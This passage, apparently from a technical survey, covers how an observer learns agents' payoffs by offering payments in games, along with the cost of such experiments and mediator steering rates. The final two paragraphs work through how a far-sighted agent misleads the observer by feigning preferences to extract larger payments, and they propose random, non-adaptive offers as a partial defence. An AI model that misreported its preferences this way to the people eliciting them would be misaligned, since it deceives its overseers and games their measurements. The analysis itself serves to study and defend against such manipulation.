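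An observer who can change the game can get around this limit by letting the player's choice determine what the opponent does. Suppose the player can pick an opponent who always cooperates or one who always defects. The original player would earn 5 against the first and 1 against the second, so it would need a payment of more than 4 to pick the defector. The altered player would earn 1 against either, so any payment would be enough. The observer could use binary search on the payment to find how W differs between the two opponents. This would not detect a constant added to all the player's payoffs, but the observer could measure the payoffs relative to not playing by offering the player a known sum to sit out.

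Experiments also require payments or lower the experimenter's payoff, as they did for the single seller. The K^(−1/2) rate of Bergerault and colleagues applies to the leader's final strategy and excludes the leader's losses while experimenting. Zhang, Chen and colleagues show that the observer cannot always keep payments small. In their example, one agent's default action reduces everyone else's payoffs to zero, so the observer must pay that agent at least 1 in every round it uses to learn about the others.

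This cost matters less if the observer can use the results for long enough. Yorulmaz and Başar combine learning with steering, in which a mediator uses recommendations and payments to lead the players to its preferred equilibrium. Over T rounds, the mediator's average payment falls about as T^(−1/8), and its average shortfall from that equilibrium falls about as T^(−1/4). After 100 million rounds, these factors are 0.1 and 0.01, so the average payment shrinks very slowly and the total paid may keep growing.

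A far-sighted agent can mislead the observer by acting as if its payoffs were different. Suppose the agent in the halving example pretends that it prefers A to B by 0.9. It refuses payments of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, accepts 0.9375 and 0.90625, and refuses the last two offers. The observer then estimates the difference at about 0.90 instead of 0.37. If the observer later pays the estimated difference for B, the agent gains about 0.53 more per round than if it had been honest. The agent also gains from lying during the search, because refusing early offers leads to higher ones. Compared with always choosing A without payment, the lying agent gains 1.10 over the seven offers, while an honest agent gains 0.135.

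The no-regret assumption rules out this behaviour, since an agent that keeps refusing 0.5 loses 0.13 in every round of the test. But this assumes the agent will not sacrifice payoff now to influence later offers. For agents that may, as in strategic concealment, the remedies are only partial. An observer could draw each payment at random and commit never to use an agent's choices in setting that agent's later offers. The agent then has no reason to lie, because each choice affects only the current round. This method is slower than the halving search, and the observer can use what it learns only on other agents with similar payoffs.
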